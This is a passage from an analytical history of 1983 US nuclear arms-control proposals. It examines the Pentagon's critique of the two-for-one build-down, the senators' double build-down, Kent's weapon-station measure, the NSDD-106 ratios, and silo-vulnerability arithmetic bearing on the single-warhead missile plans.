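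The Pentagon paper gave no figure for submarine warheads, so that figure comes from Wrenn's totals for 1982. Everything else comes from the paper, except that the paper simply set 1,000 MX warheads against the whole Minuteman force.

The paper's most persuasive argument concerned bombers. Deploying the cruise missiles would require retiring all but 52 of the older bomber weapons. Bombers that the Air Force had not converted to carry cruise missiles, including all its FB-111s, would have nothing to load. The new B-1 was supposed to fly through Soviet air defences and drop bombs, but it would have no bombs and would have to compete with the older B-52s for cruise missiles. The paper concluded that the rule would bring the United States close to disarmament in "survivable warheads" on an ordinary day, when many bombers and submarines were not on alert. It put the loss at 500 bomber warheads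 and about 1,200 submarine warheads on alert.

The arithmetic is correct. Twenty Trident submarines with 24 missiles each, 100 MXs and 250 bombers make 830 new delivery vehicles, and twice that is 1,660. But several of the conclusions do not follow from these figures.

The paper's claim that the United States would fall to "nearly half" the Soviet level is right only if B-52s in storage earn no credit. The paper used the highest American starting figure, 2,273 missiles and bombers, which included those B-52s. Subtracting 1,660 leaves 613 older systems, and adding the 830 new ones gives 1,443, or 60 percent of the Soviet total of about 2,400. The claim fits the lower starting figure of 1,929, for which the paper did not finish the calculation. The United States would then end with 1,099, or 46 percent of the Soviet total. Lehman's covering memorandum gave a smaller American deficit, of 500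 to 1,000 delivery systems, although the paper's figures imply one of between about 960 and 1,300. He may have allowed for some Soviet retirements that the paper left out.

The paper's estimate that about 1,200 submarine warheads would be lost from alert is also too high. Deploying 1,152 new warheads and retiring 2,304 old ones is a net loss of 1,152 across the whole fleet, so the estimate could be about right only if every submarine were always at sea. With half to two-thirds of the fleet at sea, the net loss on alert would be between about 580 and 770. The paper most likely subtracted the old warheads on patrol without adding the new ones.

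The submarine force would also be far from disarmed. It would lose 1,152 of its roughly 5,300 warheads, leaving about 4,150, with more than 2,000 at sea at any time. The bomber force would be cut more deeply, from 2,212 weapons to 1,132, but would still keep about half.

The paper called the American loss near-disarmament and the Soviet one an impediment. It estimated that the Typhoons would carry 980 warheads by 1986 and so require the retirement of 1,960, but that the existing Soviet submarine force had only about 1,500. It concluded that Moscow could build five Typhoons instead of six. But retiring 1,500 old warheads would allow only 750 new ones, enough for four complete boats at the paper's loading, and the Soviet Union would then have almost no other submarine missiles. If it made the required cuts within its submarine force, as the paper assumed the United States would do for the Tridents,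 it would lose about half its warheads at sea, compared with a little over a fifth for the United States.

### The assumptions behind the Pentagon's figures

The largest assumption is that new weapons must be offset by retiring older ones of the same kind, bombs for cruise missiles and Poseidons for Trident missiles. Neither Cohen's article, as far as Lehman quoted or described it, nor the senators' letter required this. The United States could have offset new submarine warheads by retiring old ICBM warheads, which were easier for the Soviet Union to destroy. Retiring all 2,152 of its ICBM warheads would have allowed it to deploy 1,076 new warheads on submarines, nearly the whole Trident programme in the paper. At the survival rates above, about 430 of the ICBM warheads would have been expected to survive, compared with between 540 and 720 of the submarine warheads replacing them.

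The administration would not have made that trade, because it wanted to keep land-based missiles and add the MX. But the trade shows that some of the damage the paper blamed on Cohen's rule came from the decision to buy the MX under it. Deploying the MX would have required retiring nearly all the Minuteman warheads, which the United States could most easily give up, and would have put their replacements in silos. New bomber and submarine weapons would then have required retiring weapons that were more likely to survive an attack.

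The paper also counted as new some weapons that the United States already had. The first two of the six Trident submarines, the Ohio and the Michigan, joined the fleet before the end of 1982. A rule that began in 1983 would have covered at most four new boats, with 768 warheads, and required 1,536 retirements instead of 2,304. The paper did not count the weapons on the B-52Ds, which the Air Force was retiring anyway, toward the required retirements. An agreement could have counted them, depending on its starting date.

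Counting rules also had a large effect. Lehman objected that the SALT rules already counted every Soviet SS-18 as carrying ten warheads. The Soviet Union could therefore load ten warheads onto SS-18s that carried fewer without retiring any in return. The United States had a loophole too. In a letter to Senators Kennedy and Hatfield, the Federation of American Scientists, which favoured the freeze, pointed out that SALT counted each Poseidon missile as fourteen warheads and each Trident I as eight. Under the two-for-one rule, retiring eight Poseidons would allow the United States to deploy seven Trident Is.

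The SALT rules change the result considerably for the Pentagon's six submarines. The paper had the United States retiring 15 Poseidon submarines, which implies that it counted about ten warheads per missile. At fourteen per missile, the United States could have reached the required 2,304 warheads by retiring 165 missiles, the number on just over ten submarines. If those missiles actually carried nine warheads each, as Feiveson and von Hippel estimated, the fleet would lose about 1,480 actual warheads and gain 1,152, for a net reduction of about 330.

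According to Clark's September 1983 paper, accountable warheads exceeded deployed ones by 1,500 on the American side and 900 on the Soviet side, so the United States had more warheads that existed only on paper to trade for real ones. Lehman's complaint about counting rules is right about the SS-18 but incomplete about the overall balance. Both loopholes were bad for anyone who wanted actual reductions. According to the same letter, the 308 SS-18s alone, at ten accountable warheads each, could be traded for 1,540 new single-warhead missiles, more than the entire Soviet ICBM force at the time.

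Finally, the paper assumed that the United States would carry out its entire programme and that the Soviet Union would do almost nothing. Its comparison of delivery vehicles kept the Soviet total at its existing level while the United States built 20 Trident submarines and 250 bombers, a programme that would have run well into the 1990s. Yet the paper expected the Soviet Union to build Typhoons and to deploy a few new solid-fuelled ICBMs by 1984. Comparing a long American programme with a short Soviet one probably made the gap look larger than it would have been.

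Even with all these assumptions, the gap is much smaller if one counts warheads, as the senators did by April. The paper's cruise missiles, Tridents and MXs would carry 3,232 new warheads, compared with 980 on the Typhoons. Starting from Feiveson and von Hippel's totals for 1982, which include bomber weapons, the United States would fall from 9,378 to 6,146 and the Soviet Union from 8,029 to 7,049. An American lead of about 1,350 would become a Soviet lead of about 900, and the United States would have 87 percent of the Soviet total, not 60 or 46. This reversal still bears out the central claim of Lehman's memorandum, that the side with more to replace would lose ground.

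### Choosing the pace and adding ceilings

The sponsors could first reply that the rule let each side choose its own pace. The United States did not have to deploy everything on the Pentagon's list. If doing so meant retiring too many old warheads, it could build fewer new ones or spread them over more years, and it could keep its existing total by building none.

This reply is stronger than it may seem, because the Pentagon compared the build-down with an American programme free of any limit. A freeze would have stopped the remaining cruise missiles, the MX and the Trident II. Under a build-down the United States could always choose the arsenal that a freeze would have left it, so its own forces could be no worse than under a freeze unless it decided that the new weapons were worth the old warheads it had to retire. The risk was that the Soviet Union could make the same trade. In the example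 of 8,000 warheads, the recently modernized side gets 500 new weapons that a freeze would have prevented and gives up only 1,000 old ones.

But the freedom to choose a pace is worth less to the side that has more to replace. A side with new weapons can wait for years with little disadvantage, while its rival must either keep old weapons or shrink its arsenal. The Federation of American Scientists, which supported a freeze, made the same objection in a letter, warning of "new inequalities in warhead totals" if one side modernized more than the other. The defect is probably real, since the Pentagon and supporters of the freeze both identified it despite opposing the plan for different reasons.

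The senators' letter offered a second remedy, warhead ceilings that would eventually accompany the rule. In the example, a common ceiling of 5,000 would close the gap by forcing the recently modernized side to retire another 2,500 warheads. But if the ceilings came later, a side that was already 2,500 warheads ahead would have little reason to agree to one, and the letter set no date beyond "ultimately." If the ceilings came with the rule from the start, the gap would be temporary, but the two governments would have to agree on the final size of their arsenals, which the build-down had allowed them to postpone.

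Reagan acknowledged the imbalance in his 12 May reply to the three senators (Reagan Library, 1983). He called a mutual build-down a useful means of reduction if the two governments applied it flexibly and negotiated it within START. He wanted variable ratios to encourage a shift to more stabilizing weapons, counting rules for all systems, and some allowance for "asymmetries in U.S. and Soviet forces" during the reductions. He also suggested suspending the build-down rule at an agreed floor.

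Varying the ratio would have let a side modernize while retiring fewer old warheads. If each of the 3,000 new warheads in the example required retiring one and a half old ones, the second side would end with 6,500 warheads instead of 5,000. Reagan's floor of 6,000 would stop the second side from shrinking below that level, so the gap could not exceed 1,500 as long as the other side had 7,500. Unlike a ceiling, it would not bring the other side down. The administration examined several versions over the summer, and according to Clark, in *Build-down Paper*, the officials working on START had orders to find out whether any was feasible and in the American interest.

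Frye also defended the rule at the March hearing by predicting that once both forces were shrinking, military planners would have to choose which weapons to keep, and would favour those that were dispersed and likely to survive. The survival test above partly supports this, since a planner who cares about retaliation should be willing to give up two silo warheads for one submarine warhead. But planners may not reason this way. In the Pentagon's own analysis, written by people who worried about survivable warheads, Minuteman missiles would be retired to offset the MX. William Hyland of the Carnegie Endowment, who sat on the panel with Frye, replied that some weapons were far more dangerous than others and that neither a freeze nor a build-down dealt with the difference. The Federation of American Scientists complained in *Arms Control Scams and Legislating Arms Control* (1983) that the rule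 left the choice of weapons to an "invisible hand". It also noted that the House had rejected a build-down substitute for the freeze by 229 votes to 190.

### The four complaints under a build-down

Of the four complaints in the lock-in charge, the build-down most directly addresses the one about ageing weapons. The United States could replace its old bombers and missiles, but only by shrinking its force, so the value of modernizing this way depends on which weapons are exchanged. Retiring two obsolete bombs for one cruise missile that could be launched from outside Soviet air defences might well be worthwhile. Retiring two Poseidon warheads for one Trident I warhead of similar survivability is harder to justify, although the Trident I's longer range gave its submarines more ocean to hide in.

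The complaint about unequal numbers also applies to a build-down. A freeze preserves any gap that exists when it begins, but a build-down creates one between equal forces whenever their weapons programmes differ. In 1983 the United States had the larger programme and, by the critics' own account, the older weapons, so the rule would have reduced its total faster than the Soviet Union's. Throw-weight would hardly have changed unless the Soviet Union chose to replace its largest missiles. Because the rule treated all warheads alike, it gave both sides a reason to make each new warhead bigger.

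The two-for-one rule's effect on the vulnerability of land-based missiles depended on what the United States built. The rule permitted new and safer weapons, but the Soviet Union did not have to retire any of its roughly 4,000 silo-killing warheads unless it deployed something new, and even then it could choose to retire others. The United States could deploy 1,000 new warheads if it retired 2,000 Minuteman warheads. If it put the new warheads on 100 MXs, it would have between about 130 and 200 silos left, depending on which Minutemen it kept, and the Soviet Union would have 20 to 30 silo-killing warheads for each silo, compared with about four before. If it put them on 1,000 single-warhead missiles in separate silos, it would have between about 1,030 and 1,100 silos, and the ratio would stay close to four.

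The rule's effect on bargaining leverage is mixed. American programmes would continue, so Moscow would have some reason to negotiate about them, as the senators told Reagan. But deploying new American weapons would also shrink the American arsenal. A Soviet government content with its recent missiles could deploy nothing new and retire nothing while the American total fell. The senators' plan of September 1983 addressed this by requiring each side to cut a minimum percentage of its warheads every year, whether or not it built anything new.

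## Adding a yearly minimum: the double build-down and the October 1983 offer

In September 1983 Cohen, Nunn and Percy added a minimum yearly cut to fix a flaw in the two-for-one rule. In the example where each side has 8,000 warheads, the recently modernized side could otherwise cancel its 500 planned warheads and stay at 8,000 indefinitely, while its rival shrank to 5,000 to complete its own programme.

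Much of the repair came from Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general who worked at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the Air Force. In his memoir *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008), Kent recalls a Senate hearing at which Nunn asked three witnesses for their opinion of the build-down and ran out of time before Kent had to answer. Nunn telephoned the next day to ask why he had kept quiet. Kent told him that the rule had "no forcing function", because nothing in it obliged either side to reduce, and that it even gave both sides a reason not to modernize. He also objected that it limited the number of weapons but not their size, so a government could replace two old missiles with one much larger missile. Nunn asked him to write something better, on condition that it was still called a build-down.

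Kent remembered the rule as applying to missiles, although the senators had been counting warheads since the spring. Both objections also apply to warheads.

### The senators' seven principles

On 9 September the three senators wrote to Brent Scowcroft, whose commission had recommended a small single-warhead missile in April. Their letter, in a Reagan Library (1983) folder, proposed seven principles:

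1. Set an immediate ceiling on ballistic missile warheads.
2. Set an immediate ceiling, at existing levels, on the total destructive capacity of each side's strategic forces.
3. Cut missile warheads by a guaranteed amount every year.
4. Favour stabilizing weapons, especially small single-warhead ICBMs, and penalize destabilizing ones, for example by charging three old warheads for each new one on a MIRVed ICBM.
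5. Cut the total destructive capacity of missiles and bombers by a guaranteed amount every year.
6. Leave both sides free to make their forces harder to destroy.
7. Seek an immediate agreement with Moscow on these rules, as a framework for a detailed START treaty.

The third and fifth principles contain the two reductions that gave the double build-down its name. Each side's missile warheads would fall from between 8,000 and 9,000 to about 5,000, at a pace set by new deployments or by the yearly percentage, whichever left fewer warheads. Destructive capacity would fall by about half.

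The senators wanted to avoid sub-limits like those in Reagan's START proposal, under which the Soviet Union could not have filled its allowance of ICBM warheads. They wrote that American and Soviet negotiators were "doomed to failure" as long as each side tried to dictate the structure of the other's forces. Under the double build-down, each government would choose its own weapons but would have to give up more for some choices than for others.

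In his press release, Nunn claimed that the plan would keep the virtue of a freeze, a cap on warheads and destructive power, and also guarantee reductions. He also claimed that it would avoid the "grave danger" of a freeze, which prohibits even changes that make a first strike less tempting.

The second and third claims are sound if the Soviet Union agreed to the plan. The first is only partly right. A freeze would also have stopped the testing and production of new types, whereas a cap on destructive power allows more accurate weapons. Kent acknowledged in his memoir that good engineers can increase a missile's explosive power and accuracy without making it larger. Because a warhead's ability to destroy a silo depends heavily on accuracy, both sides could have built more weapons able to destroy silos under the senators' caps, even as their totals fell. The United States planned to do this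 with the MX and Trident II.

### Kent's measure of destructive capacity

Kent had been working on the second decline, in a sense, since the early 1960s. As a visiting fellow at Harvard, he had argued that a treaty should limit the total destructive power of each side's missiles but not their number. In his example, each side was allowed 800 units. A government could build 100 large missiles of eight units each or 800 small missiles of one unit each. The two forces would be equally powerful, but an enemy attacking the small missiles would have to spread its own 800 units over eight times as many targets. Kent therefore expected both governments to choose small missiles.

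His critics at Harvard objected that nobody could verify the power of a Soviet warhead without intrusive inspection. He answered that nobody needed to verify it directly, because satellites could measure a missile's length and width. Those measurements would give its volume, and two countries with similar technology would get roughly similar power from a given volume.

In 1983 he and two colleagues at RAND, Edward Warner and Randall DeValk, turned this idea into a unit called the weapon station. A later paper by the three, Warner, Kent and DeValk (1985), in *Key Issues for the Strategic Offensive Force Reduction Portion of the Nuclear*, gives the formula. Each missile counts as the larger of two numbers:

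- the most warheads its owner has ever tested on that type;
- its throw-weight in kilograms divided by 400, or by 500 if it carries a single warhead.

Each missile's station count is its number of warheads or its throw-weight in kilograms divided by 400, whichever is larger. A Soviet SS-18, with ten warheads and a throw-weight of 7,600 kilograms, counts as 19 stations, nearly double its number of warheads. An American Poseidon, with a throw-weight of 1,500 kilograms, counts as 14, the number of warheads tested on it.

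Kent's memoir applies the measure to the whole Soviet force of mid-1983. It rounds the SS-18's throw-weight up to 8,000 kilograms, which gives 20 stations instead of 19.

| Soviet weapon | Number | Warheads each (SALT rules) | Throw-weight each (kg) | Stations each | Total stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-11 | 550 | 1 | 900 | 1.8 | 990 |
| SS-13 | 60 | 1 | 500 | 1.0 | 60 |
| SS-17 | 150 | 4 | 2,700 | 6.7 | 1,005 |
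| SS-18 | 308 | 10 | 8,000 | 20.0 | 6,160 |
| SS-19 | 330 | 6 | 3,600 | 9.0 | 2,970 |
| SS-N-6 (submarine) | 384 | 1 | 700 | 1.4 | 538 |
| SS-N-8 (submarine) | 292 | 1 | 700 | 1.4 | 409 |
| SS-N-18 (submarine) | 224 | 7 | 1,000 | 7.0 | 1,568 |
| Bombers | 353 | – | – | 5.5 to 8.3 | 2,286 |
| Total | | | | | 15,986 |

Bombers have no throw-weight, so Kent rated them by take-off weight. His figures imply one station for every 50,000 pounds, and twice as many for a bomber with cruise missiles. A B-52 with cruise missiles therefore counts as 19.5 stations, almost the same as an SS-18.

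The United States had 13,656 stations by the same method, 8,990 on missiles and 4,666 on active bombers. The Soviet lead was 2.9 to 1 in missile throw-weight, 1.5 to 1 in missile stations, and less than 1.2 to 1 in missile and bomber stations combined. Counting stations appealed to negotiators because a treaty that equalized throw-weight alone would have required the Soviet Union to make nearly all the cuts. Warner and colleagues thought such a treaty probably could not be negotiated.

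The "rough equality" in the senators' letter depends on which aircraft are counted. Kent's American total leaves out 308 retired B-52s in storage, and adding them would raise it to 16,674, above the Soviet figure. His Soviet total includes 210 Backfires, bombers whose range made it doubtful that they were strategic weapons, and removing them would lower it to 14,831. The comparison also depends on the formula. Warner and colleagues described a variant that adds the number of warheads to the throw-weight divided by 500. Under this formula, the SS-18 scores 25 and the Poseidon 17, so the Soviet missile is worth 1.5 Poseidons instead of 1.4. The letter left these details to "an agreed method", though the two governments could have argued about them for years.

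Still, the measure could have served the same purpose as START's limit of 110 heavy missiles without singling out one Soviet weapon. If the second decline had ended at 7,500 stations, about half the average of the two totals, the 308 SS-18s would have used 6,160 of them, leaving 1,340 for every other Soviet missile and bomber. Moscow could have kept all its SS-18s, but a replacement with ten warheads and no more than 4,000 kilograms of throw-weight would have used half as many stations.

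The measure did not by itself favour single-warhead missiles over MIRVed ones. A ten-warhead missile of 4,000 kilograms counts as ten stations, as do ten single-warhead missiles of 500 kilograms each. The ten small missiles are preferable because they are ten separate targets, and Kent relied on governments to recognise this themselves.

Warner and colleagues conceded by 1985 that many people in Washington had found the method too complicated.

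### A fixed cut of 440 warheads a year

The day after the senators wrote to Scowcroft, Reagan's advisers met to discuss the interagency paper that Clark had sent him. The senior arms control officials who wrote it needed a build-down that Congress would accept, and they preferred one with a yearly minimum and no replacement ratio.

They proposed to start from 8,800 accountable missile warheads on each side and cut 5 percent of that number, or 440 warheads, every year until both sides reached a floor of 5,000. The paper put the duration at "slightly over eight years", which works out to 8.6. If each side had instead cut 5 percent of its remaining warheads each year, the cuts would have shrunk as the forces did, and reaching 5,000 would have taken eleven years.

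The officials planned to tell Congress that the percentage had "the same effect" on missile warheads as a two-for-one rule. Under two for one, a side's total falls by one for each new warhead, so the effect is the same only if the side deploys 440 new warheads a year. If it deployed 200, its total would have fallen by 200 under the senators' original rule and by 440 under the administration's. The officials' further claim that the percentage would guarantee a Soviet reduction was better supported.

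The yearly minimum also set a new warhead limit for each year, whereas START's limit of 5,000 would have applied only at the end of the reductions. Yearly limits would have made it easier to check whether both governments were keeping pace, and would have kept either from putting off most of its cuts until the final years.

### Counting from 8,800

The officials themselves raised an objection to the starting number. The United States had only 7,300 warheads deployed and the Soviet Union 7,900, so critics could say that Washington was offering to give up 1,500 warheads that did not exist.

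The officials prepared four answers. They argued that the higher count, besides making verification possible, would stop the Soviet Union from increasing its lead in deployed warheads during the reductions. Both governments had used these rules in SALT, they added, and could probably agree on them quickly. They also said that getting down to 5,000 deployed warheads mattered more than the starting point. Finally, they wanted to avoid a quarrel about fairness, because starting from the deployed totals would have required the United States to cut 2,300 warheads and the Soviet Union 2,900. If both cut 440 a year, the Soviet Union would have taken about 16 months longer, and if both finished together, it would have had to cut faster.

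The argument about the end point is correct because no missile carried more warheads than the counting rules assigned to it. A force with 5,000 accountable warheads therefore could not have more than 5,000 actual warheads.

The claim about preventing a larger Soviet lead is too strong. After two years the limit would have been 7,920, slightly above what the Soviet Union had deployed. In principle, Moscow could have retired some missiles, loaded others more fully and kept almost all its actual warheads for those two years. The United States could have done the same for three years, until the limit reached 7,480.

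The critics would also have been right about the pace. The simplest way for the United States to comply was to retire Poseidons. At 14 accountable warheads each, 272 missiles would have covered the whole reduction of 3,800. If each missile actually carried nine, as Feiveson and von Hippel estimated, the fleet would have lost about 2,450 warheads, or some 280 a year instead of 440. That is a substantial reduction, but only about two-thirds of what the official figures implied.

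Kent's figures give some support to the choice of SALT counting rules. His count under those rules was a little lower than the government's, with 8,513 American missile warheads and 8,514 Soviet ones, so the two sides would have started almost equal. Counting deployed warheads instead would have begun with an argument about intelligence estimates.

### Bombers without their weapons

The senators' second decline would have covered missiles and bombers together. The September paper left bombers out of its preferred build-down. If Congress demanded more, the paper allowed for a build-down in the number of bombers, but it ruled out any build-down of the weapons they carried.

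The administration again argued that deeper bomber cuts should wait for the second phase of START because bombers were slow weapons of retaliation. It added that they had to get through Soviet air defences, which no treaty limited. Officials therefore refused to trade bombs on B-52s one for one with ICBM warheads. This is a fair argument against counting the two equally, but it does not justify leaving bomber weapons out altogether. Kent's measure would have counted them, and other analysts at the time proposed counting each as half a missile warhead.

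The paper listed a build-down of aircraft among the concessions to avoid if possible, but noted that it would not harm American force plans as long as B-52s in storage counted towards the starting total and the floor matched the existing START position. By Kent's count, the United States had 325 active bombers and 308 retired B-52s. Going from this total of 633 to 400, the ceiling the United States had proposed in START, would have meant scrapping 233 aircraft, all of which could have come from storage. The Air Force could even have added 75 active bombers. The Soviet Union was already below 400, with or without the Backfires, so neither government would have had to give up an aircraft in service.

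Leaving out bomber weapons also made it easier for the United States to shift from ballistic missiles to cruise missiles as its warhead total fell. The officials expected the Soviets to object to this first. Warner and colleagues, considering the American side, later similarly concluded that Washington could not expect large cuts in Soviet missiles without accepting considerable limits on what its own bombers could carry.

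### The October rules

By the end of September the administration had moved partway towards the senators' position. Reagan announced the result in the Rose Garden on 4 October (Reagan Library, 1983). He offered a "mutual, guaranteed build-down, designed to encourage stabilizing systems" and a parallel one for bombers, and he accepted that trade-offs between Soviet missiles and American bombers would be needed. He gave no percentages or ratios.

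Those were in a secret order to the negotiators of the same date, National Security Decision Directive 106, or NSDD-106, in which the White House combined the yearly minimum with replacement ratios:

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Yearly minimum | Cut about 5% of missile warheads a year, down to 5,000 |
| New warhead on a MIRVed ICBM | Retire two existing warheads |
| Two new warheads on submarine missiles | Retire three existing warheads |
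| New warhead on a single-warhead ICBM | No ratio stated |
| If the rules differ | Apply whichever produces the larger reduction that year |

Rowny's delegation was to propose the 5 percent cut outright but only to "initiate discussion" of the ratios. The White House would not add a specific ratio to the American position until officials had settled the definitions and verification rules, which it hoped they would do before the negotiating round ended.

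The second decline was even weaker. The senators had asked for a guaranteed annual cut in the destructive capacity of missiles and bombers combined. Under NSDD-106, the delegation would start talks on a parallel build-down of missile capacity and on "appropriate ways" of dealing with bombers. The officials had not agreed on what they were offering to reduce. A few days earlier, Howe, a State Department official, explained in *Information Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State* that some of them took destructive potential to mean missile throw-weight, while others included bombers.

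The delegation could discuss cruise missile limits closer to American plans than the 8,000 that the existing position allowed. It was also to propose a ban on cruise missiles with more than one nuclear warhead, which would have stopped either side from using them to get around a limit on the number of missiles.

A side that deploys *n* new warheads at a replacement ratio of *r* must reduce its total by (*r* − 1)*n*, as before, or by the yearly minimum *m*, whichever is larger. If it deploys several kinds of weapon, it adds up the reductions for each kind and compares the sum with *m*.

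Suppose that in one year the United States deployed 30 MX missiles, with 300 warheads, and one Trident submarine, with 192. The missiles would require a net reduction of 300 warheads and the submarine a net reduction of 96, for a total of 396. This is less than the yearly minimum of 440, so the minimum would apply. If the United States deployed two submarines that year, the total would be 492 and the ratios would apply.

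The ratios would therefore have mattered only to a side that was building quickly. The two-for-one ratio would have taken effect above 440 new warheads a year, the load of 44 MX missiles. The three-for-two ratio would have taken effect above 880, the load of between four and five Trident submarines and far more than the United States planned to build in a year. Below these rates, a new warhead on a MIRVed ICBM would have required exactly as many retirements as one on a submarine. The three-for-one ratio the senators suggested would have mattered more, because it would have taken effect above 220 new warheads a year, or 22 MXs.

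The yearly minimum accounted for most of the reductions, so it removed most of the practical difference between the ratios. This weakens the claim that the October offer encouraged stabilizing weapons.

### The missing ratio for single-warhead missiles

The senators had wanted the rules to favour the small single-warhead ICBM most, but NSDD-106 set no replacement ratio for it. Judging by the directive's wording, the intended ratio was probably one for one. In September the officials had considered requiring the removal of two old warheads for every new ICBM warhead, which would have given the small missile no advantage over the MX. The October directive applied that requirement only to MIRVed ICBMs. A ratio of three for two would have given the small missile no advantage over submarine missiles, and the only simple ratio below that is one for one.

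Retiring one old warhead for each new one on a small missile would not by itself have reduced the total, but the yearly minimum would still have applied. A side that deployed 500 small missiles in a year would have had to retire 940 old warheads, 500 as replacements and 440 to meet the minimum. If it had put the same 500 warheads on MXs, it would have had to retire 1,000, so choosing the safer missile would have spared it only 60 old warheads.

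### What counts as a new warhead

Any replacement ratio depends on being able to tell a new weapon from an improved old one. The September paper's main reason for preferring a percentage was the "obvious and serious verification and compliance problems" in separating new Soviet systems from modernized ones. Howe reported that most of the officials involved opposed tying cuts to modernization, partly for this reason. He was not enthusiastic himself but thought enough qualifications would make the link harmless.

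The officials listed ways the Soviet Union could accept a build-down but avoid its effects. It could propose that only modernization trigger cuts, and then put off modernizing for several years, since its forces were generally newer. It could ask for an exemption for improvements to missiles already deployed, and then introduce their successors as improvements. Or it could define a new weapon as one first flight-tested after the treaty took effect, which would have exempted three Soviet missiles in late development, the SS-X-24, the PL-5 and a successor to the SS-N-18.

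The last of these shows how much the required reduction could depend on whether a missile counted as new. Suppose the successor replaced all 224 SS-N-18s one for one and also carried seven warheads. If it counted as new, the Soviet Union would have to retire 2,352 old warheads in exchange for 1,568 new ones, a net reduction of 784. If it counted as an improvement, the ratio would require no reduction.

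With a yearly minimum, the loss is much smaller. If the replacement took two years, the ratio would require a cut of 392 warheads a year, but the minimum would require the Soviet Union to cut 440 anyway, so the definition would not change the total. A generous definition would save Moscow warheads only if it replaced the whole force in less than about 21 months. The officials were right that a country could benefit from clever definitions under a ratio alone, but the minimum they had already added removed most of that benefit.

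The yearly minimum did not remove the problem entirely. If a government could deploy MIRVed ICBMs very quickly and call them improvements, it would avoid the two-for-one reductions beyond 440 warheads a year. The two sides would also have kept accusing each other of cheating over definitions, even when the answer made no difference to the required reductions.

### A disadvantage that closes in the eighth year

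The yearly minimum greatly reduces the gap that the two-for-one rule opened between equal forces. In the example of 8,000 warheads each, 5 percent is 400 a year. The side with older weapons still plans 3,000 new warheads. It deploys 600 a year for five years, so the two-for-one rule reduces its total by 600 a year. The recently modernized side deploys its 500 over the same period, or 100 a year. The ratio would require it to reduce by only 100 a year, so the minimum of 400 applies instead. Both sides stop reducing at 5,000 warheads.

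| End of year | Recently modernized side | Side with older weapons | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 7,600 | 7,400 | 200 |
| 2 | 7,200 | 6,800 | 400 |
| 3 | 6,800 | 6,200 | 600 |
| 4 | 6,400 | 5,600 | 800 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 5,600 | 5,000 | 600 |
| 7 | 5,200 | 5,000 | 200 |
| 8 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

Without a yearly minimum, the recently modernized side would have stayed at 7,500 warheads and the gap at 2,500. With the minimum, the gap peaks at 1,000 and disappears in the eighth year. By then, 60 percent of the warheads on the side with older weapons are new, compared with 10 percent on the other side.

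The side with older weapons is still behind for more than seven years, and at the worst point its rival has a fifth more warheads. If the treaty collapsed at the end of the fifth year, that side would begin the next arms race 1,000 warheads behind. It would also have 3,000 new weapons and working production lines, but these might not do much to reassure a government that had just accused its rival of superiority.

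It could avoid the gap by building more slowly. At 400 new warheads a year, the two-for-one rule requires a net reduction of 400, the same as its rival's yearly minimum. The two totals would then fall together, but the programme of 3,000 warheads would take seven and a half years instead of five. It could also avoid the gap without slowing down, by deploying submarine missiles instead. At three for two, 600 new warheads a year require a net reduction of only 300, so both sides have to meet the same yearly minimum and no gap opens. A gap appears only when a side builds MIRVed ICBMs so fast that the two-for-one rule requires a larger reduction than the yearly minimum.

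## Steering replacements toward single-warhead missiles: the Scowcroft Commission

The October 1983 ratios gave governments little reason to choose small missiles over MIRVed ones. The choice mattered because a given number of warheads is a more tempting target when they are concentrated on fewer missiles.

### Two warheads against one silo

Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at a silo, and each has an 80 percent chance of destroying it. The chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, so the attack succeeds 96 percent of the time. For the two warheads used, the attacker destroys an average of 9.6 warheads if the silo holds a ten-warhead missile, but only 0.96 if it holds a single-warhead missile.

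In general, *k* attacking warheads, each with a chance *p* of success, destroy on average

m[1 − (1 − p)^k]

warheads when the missile in the silo carries *m*. With two attackers at 80 percent, the attacker comes out ahead against a missile with three or more warheads, and falls just short of breaking even against one with two.

The table compares forces in which both sides have the same missiles and one side strikes first.

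| Force on each side | Warheads used in the attack | Warheads destroyed | Attacker has left | Defender has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 missiles with ten warheads each | 1,000 | 4,800 | 4,000 | 200 |
| 50 missiles with ten warheads each | 100 | 480 | 400 | 20 |
| 500 missiles with one warhead each | 500 | 240 | 0 | 260 |

Cutting both forces by 90 percent, from 5,000 warheads to 500, leaves the attacker with the same twenty-to-one advantage. Spreading the remaining 500 warheads over 500 missiles removes that advantage, because the attacker uses its whole force to destroy less than half of the other side's force.

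The 80 percent figure is an illustrative value that combines the effects of the attacking missile's reliability, its accuracy and the strength of the silo. Feiveson and von Hippel assumed that a fifth of silos would survive two warheads each, which implies that each warhead has about a 55 percent chance of destroying its silo and lowers the two results to 8 and 0.8. The calculation assumes that the two warheads succeed or fail independently, but the first explosion might disable the second warhead, or one guidance error might make both miss. It also assumes that the missile is still in its silo when the warheads arrive and that the silo is undefended.

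The table also gives both sides equal forces. An attacker with 5,000 ICBM warheads could aim two at each of 1,000 single-warhead silos, destroy 960 and have 3,000 left. Small missiles in silos therefore protect a country only if its rival does not have many more warheads than the country has silos.

Mobile missiles change the calculation, because an attacker that cannot find a launcher has to cover the whole area where it might be. Suppose 500 launchers move around an area of 8,000 square miles, and each warhead that works disables any launcher within 8 square miles. Covering the whole area takes 1,000 warheads and destroys about 400 launchers, or 0.4 per warhead used, which is hardly better for the defender than silos. But if the launchers scatter on warning over four times the area, the attacker needs 4,000 warheads for the same result. If stronger launchers also halve the area each warhead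 covers, it needs 8,000, slightly more than all the missile warheads the Soviet Union had deployed in 1983. The gain disappears if the attacker can track the launchers, since a vehicle is much easier to destroy than a silo. Throw-weight matters here too, because a missile with more of it can carry larger warheads, which cover more ground.

### Gore's and Kissinger's plans

In 1982 Albert Gore, then a Democratic congressman from Tennessee, proposed that both countries reduce their multiple-warhead missiles and deploy mobile single-warhead ones. By May 1983 the Federation of American Scientists, which opposed the idea, was describing him as one of the idea's leading backers.

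Kissinger proposed the most drastic version in his March 1983 essay in Time. He wanted both countries to replace their land-based forces over about ten years with a small number of single-warhead missiles, perhaps 500 each. Each government could choose silos or mobile launchers. A limit on throw-weight would prevent either from building very large single-warhead missiles. Submarines would also move to single-warhead missiles, over about 15 years. At 500 missiles a side, the land-based part of the plan matches the last row of the table.

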